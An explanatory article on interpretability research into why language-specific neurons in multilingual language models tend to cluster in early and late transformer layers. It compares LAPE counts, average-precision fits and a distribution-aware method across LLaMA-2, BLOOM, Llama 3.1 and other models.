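# Why language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last transformer layers

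## Neurons, layers and what counts as language-specific

A multilingual language model handles many languages with one set of weights, but a small share of its units, called neurons, each fire mainly on text in one language, such as French or Chinese. Two 2024 papers found most of these language-specific neurons in the layers near the input and output, and few in the middle. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern for models including LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, and *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) reported it for XGLM, BLOOM and LLaMA-2. Newer models fit the pattern less well. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) places the language-specific neurons of Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse mostly in the later layers, so some models may lack the cluster near the input.

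### From a token to a prediction

All of these models are decoder transformers, networks that take in a text and predict what comes next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, word fragments and single characters. Suppose the prompt is the French "Le chat boit du" ("The cat drinks some") and each word is one token. We will follow the last position, "du", where the model should predict "lait" (milk).

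The model starts by looking up "du" in its embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with 16 layers, a row has 2,048 numbers. This row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector for each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

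rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + attnᵢ + ffnᵢ

Here rᵢ is the vector after layer i, r₀ is the embedding, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "du" can take in information from "chat" and "boit". The feed-forward block then processes each position's vector separately.

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information stays in the stream until a later layer actively cancels it. Whatever marks "du" as French in the embedding can therefore reach the last layer even if no layer in between reinforces it.

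After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that also has one row per vocabulary token. This gives a score for every token, which the model converts into a probability. If the model predicts well, "lait" has one of the highest probabilities.

The vector at this position thus starts as a representation of "du" and ends as a prediction of "lait". The first layers, often called the "bottom" layers, are closest to the input token, and the last, or "top", layers are closest to the output token. Tokens often visibly belong to one language or script, so it would not be surprising if the embedding and unembedding matrices had language-specific parts. Kojima and colleagues excluded both matrices from their count for this reason, so the clusters they found are in the layers between them.

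### What a neuron is

In the strict sense, the neurons are in the feed-forward block. The older form of the block, which BLOOM uses, multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream. Noam Shazeer proposed gated versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and one of them, SwiGLU, is now standard; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Without bias terms the formula is

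FFN(x) = (Swish(xG) ⊗ xU) D

The input x is the residual vector after normalisation. G, U and D are matrices of learned weights, and ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero, and its lowest value is about −0.28.

A neuron is one entry of the list inside the brackets. Neuron j has a column gⱼ of G, a column uⱼ of U and a row dⱼ of D, and for each token it has an activation value

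aⱼ = Swish(x·gⱼ) × (x·uⱼ)

The block's output is the sum of all the rows dⱼ, each multiplied by its aⱼ. LLaMA-2 7B has about 352,000 such neurons, or about 11,000 in each of its 32 layers.

Each neuron has an input side, the vectors gⱼ and uⱼ, which determine when it fires, and an output side, the vector dⱼ, which it then adds to the residual stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called the two sides keys and values and examined both in a 16-layer English model whose neurons were ungated, with one input vector each. For the input side, they sampled ten neurons per layer, collected the 25 stretches of text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word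 "substitutes". In higher layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

The output side behaved differently. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output embedding to find its highest-scoring token, then checked whether that token came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but well above the roughly 0.0004% expected from random guessing. Neurons that fire on French could differ in a similar way. One near the input could fire because its input side matches French word fragments, while one near the output could fire during French text and raise the scores of French tokens. Counting activations would classify both as French-specific without showing this difference.

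Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If x·gⱼ is large and x·uⱼ is far below zero, the neuron subtracts its output vector. The same French neuron could therefore promote a set of tokens in one sentence and suppress it in the next.

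Neurons are a more meaningful unit to count than the 2,048 coordinates of the residual stream because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, and rotate the matrices around it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates have no special significance. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects in a standard test, which is a good reason to take single neurons seriously. But a language is a much broader property than singular or plural, and it could still be spread thinly over many thousands of neurons.

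### Scoring a neuron by language

Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded how often every neuron fired. The languages were English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and, except for BLOOM, Japanese. They counted a neuron as firing on a token when the gate part of its activation, Swish(x·gⱼ), was above zero.

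Let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which a given neuron fires. The seven rates need not sum to one, so the next step divides each by their total:

qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)

The score is the entropy of the result, which Tang and colleagues call language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₇ ln q₇)

Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For seven languages, it ranges from 0, when the neuron fires for only one language, to ln 7 (about 1.95), when it fires equally often for all of them.

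Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of six other languages. The rates sum to 0.72, so French has a share of 0.833 and each other language has 0.028. The French term adds 0.15 to the entropy and the other six add 0.60 between them, for a LAPE of about 0.75. The table compares this neuron with four other invented ones.

| Firing rates | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|
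| French 60%, each other language 2% | 0.75 |
| French 0.6%, each other language 0.02% | 0.75 |
| Chinese and Japanese 60%, each other language 2% | 1.03 |
| French 98%, each other language 60% | 1.93 |
| All seven languages 30% | 1.95 |

The score depends only on the ratios between the firing rates, as the first two rows show. A neuron that hardly ever fires can score as low as one that fires often, so Tang and colleagues also required a minimum firing rate in at least one language. Of the neurons that met this requirement, they kept those in the lowest 1% of scores. The fourth neuron fires clearly more often for French, but its score is close to that of a neuron with no preference because it also fires often for the other languages.

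LAPE also ignores x·uⱼ and the output vector dⱼ, because it depends only on the sign of x·gⱼ. A neuron with an open gate therefore counts as firing even when x·uⱼ is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Another early score, from Kojima and colleagues, is a neuron's average precision as a language classifier, meaning how well its average output over a text separates texts in the target language from the rest. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how far removing a neuron moves the layer's output vector.

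Both groups also use the word "neuron" more broadly than Tang and colleagues do. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, nearly four times as many as Tang and colleagues. This total matches the number of outputs from all the weight matrices in every layer, including attention. Zhao and colleagues count any single row or column of a parameter matrix as a neuron, again including attention. So when the three groups agree on where the neurons lie, they are describing somewhat different objects.

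### The logit lens

Researchers also look directly at what the residual stream holds partway through the network. The usual tool is the logit lens. It takes the vector from a middle layer, treats it as though it had come from the last one, and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it. The score for token v at layer ℓ is

scoreᵥ = Norm(rℓ) · wᵥ

where wᵥ is the token's row in the unembedding. The calculation is possible because the vector has the same length at every layer, and it often gives sensible results because each layer only adds to what is already there. In the example above, one could read off at which layer "lait" first comes out on top, and whether the English "milk" was ahead of it earlier.

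Training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's vectors, so the logit lens's scores can be badly calibrated in earlier layers. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the lens only to the last ten layers and treats its output as evidence of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence. The lens fails outright on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reported that it gives implausible predictions for BLOOM, one of the models behind the original two-ends finding.

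Their remedy, the tuned lens, passes the vector through a map fitted on a corpus before decoding it, but the output can depend on the language of that corpus. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one type of lens to the model Ministral-3-8B twice, once on English text and once on Chinese, and applied both versions to identical vectors. At one layer the two versions gave different top tokens for every prompt, whereas refits on the same language gave different top tokens for at most 10% of prompts. They conclude that the language of the decoded tokens does not by itself establish the language of the computation.

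### Sitting, present, used

Three questions are easy to confuse: where the language-selective neurons sit, where information about the language is present, and where the model uses that information. Researchers locate the neurons with LAPE and similar scores. To find out whether information about the language is present at a layer, they train a simple classifier on that layer's vectors and measure how accurately it identifies the language. To show that the model uses the information, they have to change something at the layer and check whether the output changes.

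A layer can evidently encode the language of a text without having many language-specific neurons. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier on averaged token vectors from each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to identify a text's language from about 200 options. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. This result is fairly unsurprising because the residual stream is additive, so language information from the embedding can persist through later layers. Many neurons with slight language preferences could also together give a classifier enough signal, even if none of them would pass a LAPE cut-off.

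Features that distinguish languages do not necessarily affect the output language either. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) worked mainly with a 34-layer Gemma 3 model on translation prompts. They copied the residual vector at the prompt's last position from one run into another, one layer at a time, to see how the output changed. They also broke the vectors down with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. In the later layers, these features clearly distinguished closely related target languages, yet interventions at the last prompt position did not change the output language. The model may still use the distinction at other positions. Conversely, copying a vector at a middle layer could switch the output to English. The switch behaved like a single direction added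 to the residual stream, but no set of sparse features reproduced it.

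## How many language-specific neurons each layer holds

All the models below have a cluster of language-specific neurons in their later layers. A cluster in the first layers is less common. When measured with LAPE, this early cluster is large in LLaMA-2, modest in SmolLM3-3B, almost absent in Llama 3.1 8B and absent in BLOOM 7B.

The most detailed counts come from two papers. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues list the number of language-specific neurons for each layer and language in BLOOM 7B and three sizes of LLaMA-2. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different score but also gives LAPE counts, for comparison, for Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from 2025. Both papers use the same seven languages (six for BLOOM). The table shows shares calculated from their figures. The percentages in brackets are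 what an even spread over all layers would give.

| Model | Layers | First five layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 27% (16%) | last 8: 40% (25%) |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 28% (13%) | last 10: 33% (25%) |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 80 | 24% (6%) | last 20: 44% (25%) |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | under 0.1% (17%) | last 8: 97% (27%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4% (16%) | last 8: 67% (25%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 12% (14%) | last 8: 59% (22%) |

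Only the LLaMA-2 models have more language-specific neurons in their first five layers than they would if those neurons were spread evenly across all layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first five layers have about a quarter of the number an even spread would give.

### Entries and neurons

The 2026 paper counts each neuron once, but Tang and colleagues list a neuron under every language in which its firing rate exceeds a threshold, which for LLaMA-2 70B is 51.5% of tokens. A neuron that exceeds the threshold for both Chinese and Japanese is therefore listed twice, and about a quarter of the neurons for those two languages are shared. The totals for the seven languages in LLaMA-2 70B add up to 34,527, although the model has only around 23,000 distinct language-specific neurons. Below, an "entry" is one neuron listed under one language.

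The paper's best-known number is the roughly 7,000 language-specific neurons in layer 2 of LLaMA-2 70B. The exact figure is 6,884, but it counts a neuron once for each language it is specific to. The number of distinct neurons is somewhere between 1,589, the count for Vietnamese alone, and 6,884. Layer 2 therefore holds between 7% and 30% of the model's language-specific neurons. An even spread would put 1.25% in each layer, so double counting may exaggerate the peak but can't account for all of it.

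Tang and colleagues number layers from 1, while the 2026 paper and *Language Arithmetics* number them from 0. The layer numbers below follow each paper's own convention.

### LLaMA-2

In LLaMA-2 70B, most of the early cluster is in layer 2. Layer 1 has 795 entries, layer 2 has 6,884, layer 3 has 26 and layer 4 has 543. The counts then stay low from layer 5 to layer 47, more than half the network, averaging about 100 entries per layer out of roughly 28,600 neurons.

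The late cluster starts abruptly, with the count jumping from about 110 entries in layer 47 to over 400 in layer 48. It climbs to 762 in layer 60, drops to around 360 by layer 68, and then rises again to between 1,364 and 1,878 in each of the last four layers. Tang and colleagues describe the overall shape as a skewed "U", which is fair, but the two sides are very unequal, with 24% of the entries in layers 1 to 4 and 64% in layers 48 to 80.

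In the smaller models, the counts also start high and drop sharply, but then rise more gradually. In LLaMA-2 7B, layer 1 has 1,144 of the 5,024 entries, layer 2 has 160, layer 3 has seven and layer 4 has none. No layer from 5 to 16 has more than 75. The counts then peak in layers 23 to 27, at 260 to 316 entries each, and fall slightly towards the end, with 220 in the final layer. In LLaMA-2 13B, the first two layers have 1,236 and 1,027 entries, and the third has nine.

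"The first and last layers" is thus a loose description even for LLaMA-2. The early cluster covers one or two layers, and the late one a third of the network or more. The emptiest part comes somewhat before the middle. In the 7B model, layers 3 to 12 hold 4% of the entries, while layers 13 to 22 hold 19%.

The distribution across layers also differs between languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, the hump around layer 60 consists mainly of French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons. Spanish has 208 entries in layer 60 and 220 in the final layer. Chinese has only 59 in layer 60 but 484 in the final layer, and Japanese has 54 and 438. Chinese and Japanese together account for about half of all entries in the final layer. The 7B model has a similar pattern, with 86 French, 72 Spanish and 88 Indonesian entries in layer 27 but just seven Japanese.

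The Latin alphabet alone doesn't seem to explain the hump in French, Spanish and Indonesian. Vietnamese also uses Latin letters, but in the 70B model its hump is much weaker, with 84 entries in layer 60 and 179 in the final layer.

English has 836 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, while every other language has between about 5,000 and 6,200. Tang and colleagues suspect that the dominant language in the training data needs fewer neurons of its own. Of the English neurons, 42% are in the first two layers, and English has more neurons in layer 1 than any other language.

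### BLOOM

BLOOM 7B has no early cluster. Tang and colleagues found no language-specific neurons in its first four layers and only ten entries in its first ten layers. Layers 21 to 30 hold 5,996 of the model's 6,070 entries (99%). The count increases with every layer in this range, by about 50% on average, from 40 in layer 21 to 1,837 in layer 30.

Indonesian contributes 47% of these entries, although it made up only 1.39% of BLOOM's training data, the smallest share among the six languages. The curve's overall shape doesn't depend on Indonesian, because 98% of the entries for the other five languages are in the last ten layers.

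The abstract and conclusion of the same paper nevertheless place language-specific neurons in the "top and bottom layers" without excepting BLOOM. *Language Arithmetics* notes the discrepancy and groups BLOOM with the newer models, whose language-specific neurons are mostly in the late layers.

Kojima and colleagues report the opposite for BLOOM, with clusters at both ends in versions with 560 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. For each language, they ranked the neurons by average precision and kept the top and bottom 1,000. The bottom neurons are also informative because their output tends to be lower in the target language than in the others.

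They show the layer counts only as histograms, but they also fitted a beta distribution to each histogram, which makes the shapes easier to compare. If x is the depth in the network, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, the density of neurons at x is proportional to

x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1)

The density rises towards the first layer when α is below 1 and towards the last layer when β is below 1, so the curve is U-shaped when both are. With α and β both at 0.5, for example, about 20% of the neurons are in the first tenth of the layers and another 20% are in the last tenth. The top Spanish neurons in the smallest model of XGLM, another multilingual family, come close to this, with values of 0.51 and 0.52.

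The next table gives α and β for the top 1,000 neurons in some of the other models.

| Model | German | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 1.74, 0.66 | 0.56, 0.48 | 0.52, 0.45 | 0.69, 0.56 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 2.14, 0.62 | 0.61, 0.47 | 0.65, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.52 |
| BLOOM 3B | 2.12, 0.65 | 0.83, 0.43 | 0.95, 0.44 | 0.89, 0.48 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1.06, 0.53 | 1.37, 0.56 | 1.76, 0.58 | 0.48, 0.70 |

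The late cluster appears for all six languages in all eight models, with β below 1 in each of the 48 fits for the top neurons. The early cluster is less consistent. German neurons have no early cluster in any of the BLOOM models, perhaps because German was not deliberately included in BLOOM's training data. However, Japanese was not deliberately included either, and Japanese neurons do have an early cluster.

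LLaMA-2 7B is a bigger problem for the claim that the pattern holds for every language and model. The average-precision fits for German, French and Spanish all have α above 1, so the density falls towards the first layer. Only the Chinese neurons in the table are skewed towards the early layers. But Tang and colleagues, using LAPE, list 220 French and 195 Spanish entries in layer 1 of this model, more than in any other layer. The disagreement is reversed in BLOOM, where average precision finds an early cluster and LAPE does not.

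The BLOOM results may be partly compatible, since Tang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version and the largest that Kojima and colleagues used had 3 billion. In the table, α increases with model size for French, Spanish and Chinese, and for Spanish it nearly reaches 1. If this continued, the early cluster would have nearly disappeared at 7 billion parameters. But the evidence for such a trend is thin. The English values hardly change with size (0.56, 0.54 and 0.56), and neither do those for the bottom 1,000 French neurons. The papers also differ in their score, their texts and what they count as a neuron, and they have no BLOOM size in common.

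### Newer models

Llama 3.1 8B is the best-studied of the newer models. *Language Arithmetics* applied LAPE to it using up to 500 MB of text in each of 21 languages, including Tibetan, Maltese and Hindi. Most of the language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. Layers 0 to 15 had few, apart from small peaks around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9.

The counts in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* are very similar. The two layers with the most language-specific neurons are also 27 and 28, with 604 and 691, and there are small early peaks of 90 in layer 3 and 36 in layer 9. This paper used only seven languages and 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia for each, so the pattern does not seem to depend much on the choice of languages or texts.

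Llama 3.1 8B and LLaMA-2 7B both have 32 layers, so their layers can be compared directly. The table numbers both models' layers from 1. The LLaMA-2 column lists the number of entries, and the Llama 3.1 column lists the number of neurons.

| Layers | LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 26% | 3% |
| 5–8 | 2% | 2% |
| 9–12 | 2% | 2% |
| 13–16 | 5% | 2% |
| 17–20 | 8% | 11% |
| 21–24 | 17% | 13% |
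| 25–28 | 22% | 32% |
| 29–32 | 18% | 35% |

The missing early peak is the largest difference, but the late cluster also differs. Outside the first four layers, the last eight layers hold 54% of the entries in LLaMA-2 7B and 69% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

The distribution across layers again differs somewhat by language. In *Language Arithmetics*, the neurons for Germanic languages such as Dutch and Swedish centre on layers 24 to 26 of Llama 3.1, while those for Tibetan and Chinese are the most concentrated in the deep layers. Languages in non-Latin scripts also tend to have more neurons. Tibetan has 1,492, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, compared with 298 for Spanish and 61 for English. A curve that adds up all the languages will therefore reflect Tibetan far more than English.

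The late pattern also appears in other models and after instruction tuning. *Language Arithmetics* found similar distributions in Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, and in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Aya Expanse, a model family trained for multilingual use. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, applies LAPE to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 32 languages. The number of language-specific neurons rises sharply from layer 16, and they cluster in layers 24 to 28. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't bring the early cluster back. This confirmation is not fully independent, because the benchmark and *Language Arithmetics* come from the same research group.

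*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) has the cleanest comparison between old and new models. Its main subject is neurons that respond to cultural content, but Namazifard and Galke first had to find the language-specific ones. They ran LAPE on LLaMA-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using the same six languages and 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language. LLaMA-2 had a second, smaller peak in its first layers, while the neurons in the other three models were concentrated in the upper layers. Because the method was the same for all four, the difference must come from the models.

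### How U-shaped are the new curves?

The LAPE neuron counts for Llama 3.1 8B look more like a single late hump with a small bump near the start than a U shape, although *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* calls its distributions U-shaped and says that the neurons concentrate in the early and late layers. Layers 0 to 4 have 180 of the 4,587 neurons, and half of these 180 are in layer 3. The average is 36 neurons per layer in layers 0 to 4, 22 in layers 5 to 15, and 385 in the last eight layers. Counts fall from 691 in layer 28 to 177 in layer 31, the final layer.

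The description fits SmolLM3-3B better. Its first five layers have 491 of its 3,962 language-specific neurons, or 98 per layer, while the next eleven average nine. Layer 4 has 243, nearly as many as layer 31's 253. The counts keep rising after layer 31 and peak at 394 in the final layer. So SmolLM3 does have an early cluster, although it is uneven (layer 1 has eight neurons) and much smaller than the late one.

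### Is it really old against new?

*Language Arithmetics* contrasts recent models with older ones and suggests that differences in architecture or training data explain the change. But age alone is a poor predictor of whether a model has an early cluster under LAPE. BLOOM is older than LLaMA-2 and has none, while SmolLM3 is newer than Llama 3.1 and has one. Based on the LAPE counts, it would be more accurate to call LLaMA-2 the unusual case.

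Training mostly on English is not enough to produce the early peak, although it would be a natural explanation for the one in LLaMA-2. According to Tang and colleagues, LLaMA-2's training data were 89.7% English, and none of the other six languages they studied made up more than 0.16%. English was only about a third of BLOOM's data. But only about 5% of Llama 3.1's training data were in languages other than English, and its early cluster has still almost disappeared. Llama 3.1 also has a much larger vocabulary than LLaMA-2, which could matter more in the first layers.

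Shares are also harder to compare between models because LAPE selects a fixed fraction of the whole network's neurons. If a new model's late neurons are more selective than an old model's, they will push early neurons out of the selection, even if the early neurons are just as selective as before. A low share in the first layers therefore does not prove that those layers have lost their language-specific neurons.

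### Models without layer counts

The evidence covers fewer models than the papers' summaries might suggest. Tang and colleagues' abstract mentions Mistral alongside LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, but for Mistral 7B they show only how the model's predictions worsen after they switch off its language-specific neurons. They give no layer counts for it, or for OPT and Phi-2, which they tested in the same way. The closest substitute for Mistral 7B is Mistral Nemo in *Language Arithmetics*.

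Namazifard and Galke's chart for Gemma 3 shows language-specific neurons concentrated in the late layers, but they give no table of numbers. Their Qwen2.5 7B result is based on only 1,004 neurons, compared with 4,588 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the distribution across layers is less certain. For the newer Qwen3 4B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives LAPE neuron totals for each language, such as 530 for Chinese and 90 for English, but does not break them down by layer.

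None of these papers counts neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, the design behind DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A neuron can fire only on tokens sent to its expert. If the router tended to send French tokens to certain experts, LAPE could classify all the neurons in those experts as French-specific, whatever their own weights respond to. Counting language-specific neurons per layer in these models would require separating the effect of routing from the neurons' own responses.

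## How the counting method changes the result

To count language-specific neurons in each layer, researchers have to decide what a neuron is, how often it must fire, how to score its preference for a language, where to put the cut-off and which texts to use. Any of these choices can change how the counted neurons are distributed across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the late cluster appears under all three scores for which layer counts exist. The early cluster depends more on the method, and a score based on removing neurons shows no dip in the middle feed-forward blocks of Mistral 7B.

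### The unit

The total of 1,359,872 neurons that Kojima and colleagues give for LLaMA-2 7B follows from the sizes of the weight matrices. The residual stream in this model has 4,096 numbers and each feed-forward block has 11,008 neurons. In each of the 32 layers, the four attention matrices have 4,096 outputs each, the matrices G and U have 11,008 each, and D has 4,096:

32 × (4 × 4,096 + 2 × 11,008 + 4,096) = 1,359,872

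Tang and colleagues count only the feed-forward neurons, which gives 32 × 11,008 = 352,256.

The larger total counts each feed-forward neuron twice, once for its output from G and once for its output from U. Another 39% of the units are in attention. About a fifth of the units, the outputs of D and of the last attention matrix, are single coordinates of the vectors that a layer adds to the residual stream. The rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues implies that there is no particular reason for such a coordinate to mean anything by itself.

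Kojima and colleagues count all these units together in their histograms. A peak in the first layers could therefore consist mostly of attention units, which would not conflict with a low LAPE count of feed-forward neurons in those layers.

They also select a fixed number of units per language, the top and bottom 1,000, regardless of model size. A thousand units are 0.45% of BLOOM 560M but only 0.14% of BLOOM 3B, so the selection is about three times as strict in the larger model. This is another reason to be cautious about the apparent weakening of BLOOM's early cluster as the model grows.

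### The activity filter

Tang and colleagues require a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model (51.5% in LLaMA-2 70B).

The filter excludes neurons that fire on too few tokens in every language, even if they strongly prefer one language. Suppose one neuron fires on 60% of French tokens and 6% of the tokens in each of six other languages, and a second neuron fires on 10% and 1%. Both fire ten times as often on French, so both have a share of 0.625 for French and 0.0625 for each other language, which gives a LAPE of 0.29 + 1.04 = 1.33 nats. In LLaMA-2 70B, only the first neuron passes the filter. The second neuron's 10% rate on French is too low for it to count as language-specific, however low its other six rates are.

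*Language Arithmetics* describes LAPE as filtering neurons by firing rate before ranking them. With seven languages, each neuron has seven firing rates, so the top 5% of rates can belong to anywhere between 5% and 35% of the neurons, and the filter removes at least 65%. LAPE then keeps 1% of all the neurons in the model (4,587 of 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B), which is between one in 35 and one in five of those that pass the filter.

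LAPE can therefore only find neurons that respond to something very common in a language. A neuron that fires only on a single French word is highly specific to French, but it is inactive on nearly all French tokens. If the first layers contain many such neurons, LAPE will miss them.

There is good evidence that some models have rarely firing neurons in their early layers. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, measured how often neurons fire in OPT, a family of mostly English models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ungated feed-forward blocks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, so a neuron either fires or contributes nothing. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were in the first half of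 the network, with almost none in the second half, and the layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the remaining neurons fired least often. A filter pooled across all layers of such a model would remove far more neurons from the first half than from the second.

This is a plausible explanation for why LAPE finds almost nothing in BLOOM's early layers. BLOOM also has ungated blocks, and *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that neurons that do not activate in any of ten languages are the most common type in BLOOMZ-7B, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. But that count covers the whole model, and none of these papers reports BLOOM's firing rates layer by layer. The average-precision results also fit the explanation, because that method finds an early cluster in the smaller BLOOM models. Its score has no activity filter and depends only on how a unit's average outputs rank the texts,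 so a tiny but consistent difference between French and other texts is enough for a high score. This is weak support, though, because the units and model sizes also differ from those in the LAPE results. BLOOM's early neurons may instead fire often but about equally in every language. Repeating the count with a separate filter for each layer would distinguish the two explanations.

The filter has the opposite effect in Llama 3.1 8B. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports the average firing rate in each layer over seven languages. The rate is 34% in the first four layers, falls to 17% in layers 16 to 19 (numbered from 0) and rises to 37% in the last four, peaking at 48% in the final layer. SmolLM3-3B also has high rates at both ends, with 46% in the first layer and 45% in the last.

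So the firing rate is also U-shaped across layers, but in the early layers the filter evidently doesn't simply carry this shape over to the language-specific neurons. In Llama 3.1, the first four layers are about twice as active as layers 16 to 19 but have 146 LAPE neurons, compared with 511 in the later group. In SmolLM3, layer 0 is the most active and has 44 LAPE neurons, while layer 4 has less than half its firing rate and 243 LAPE neurons. High activity may still contribute to the late cluster, where firing rates and neuron counts mostly rise together. A layer's average firing rate is also only a rough guide, because the filter's effect depends on how many neurons in the layer exceed the threshold in at least one language.

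### The sign rule

LAPE records only whether the gate part is above zero, so it misses two kinds of difference between languages. A neuron might fire on nearly every token but twice as strongly on French, and its LAPE would still be at the maximum because its firing rates are equal across languages. Another neuron might be below zero on one language and above zero on all the others.

A neuron that never fires on English and fires equally often on six other languages separates English from the others perfectly. But its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats, close to the maximum of 1.95, so it has no chance of being among the lowest 1% of scores.

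The distribution-aware method compares the whole range of activation values instead. For each neuron and each language k, it builds a histogram of the gate activations on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which approximates a probability density pₖ(v). The overlap between two languages k and m is the area that their two densities share:

S(k, m) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₘ(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if its values never coincide. It doesn't depend on whether the values are positive or negative.

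The next step chooses one of the 63 ways to split the seven languages into two groups. For each split, the method finds the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. It then chooses the split for which this largest overlap is smallest. The smaller group in that split is the neuron's candidate set of languages.

In an invented example, a neuron has an overlap of 0.7 between French and Spanish, 0.2 between French and Chinese, and 0.3 between Spanish and Chinese. Separating French or Spanish from the other two languages leaves an overlap of 0.7 across the split, while separating Chinese leaves at most 0.3, so Chinese is the candidate. The method accepts the neuron if the largest overlap across the split is at or below a threshold, about 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, 3,626 neurons qualify. The smaller group contains one language for 2,972 of them and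 two or three for the other 654, most often Chinese and Japanese together.

The table compares the result with LAPE and with a 2026 variant of LAPE by Zhang and colleagues, the paper's second baseline. The variant subtracts a multiple of a neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy, so it favours active neurons. The last three columns give the share of each method's neurons in each group of layers of Llama 3.1 8B, calculated from the paper's counts.

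| Layers | Average firing rate | LAPE | LAPE favouring active neurons | Distribution-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 34% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 4–7 | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 8–11 | 21% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 12–15 | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 16–19 | 17% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| 20–23 | 20% | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 24–27 | 27% | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| 28–31 | 37% | 35% | 53% | 55% |

All three scores place between 67% and 79% of the language-specific neurons in the last eight layers and almost none in the first half of the network. The distribution-aware method has neither an activity filter nor a sign rule, so these choices can't be the reason for Llama 3.1's late cluster or its lack of a substantial early one.

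The agreement is more striking because the methods mostly select different neurons. Only 989 of the 4,587 neurons selected by LAPE are among the 2,972 single-language neurons found by the distribution-aware method. Apparently the late layers contain many neurons that behave differently across languages in some way, and each method selects a different subset of them.

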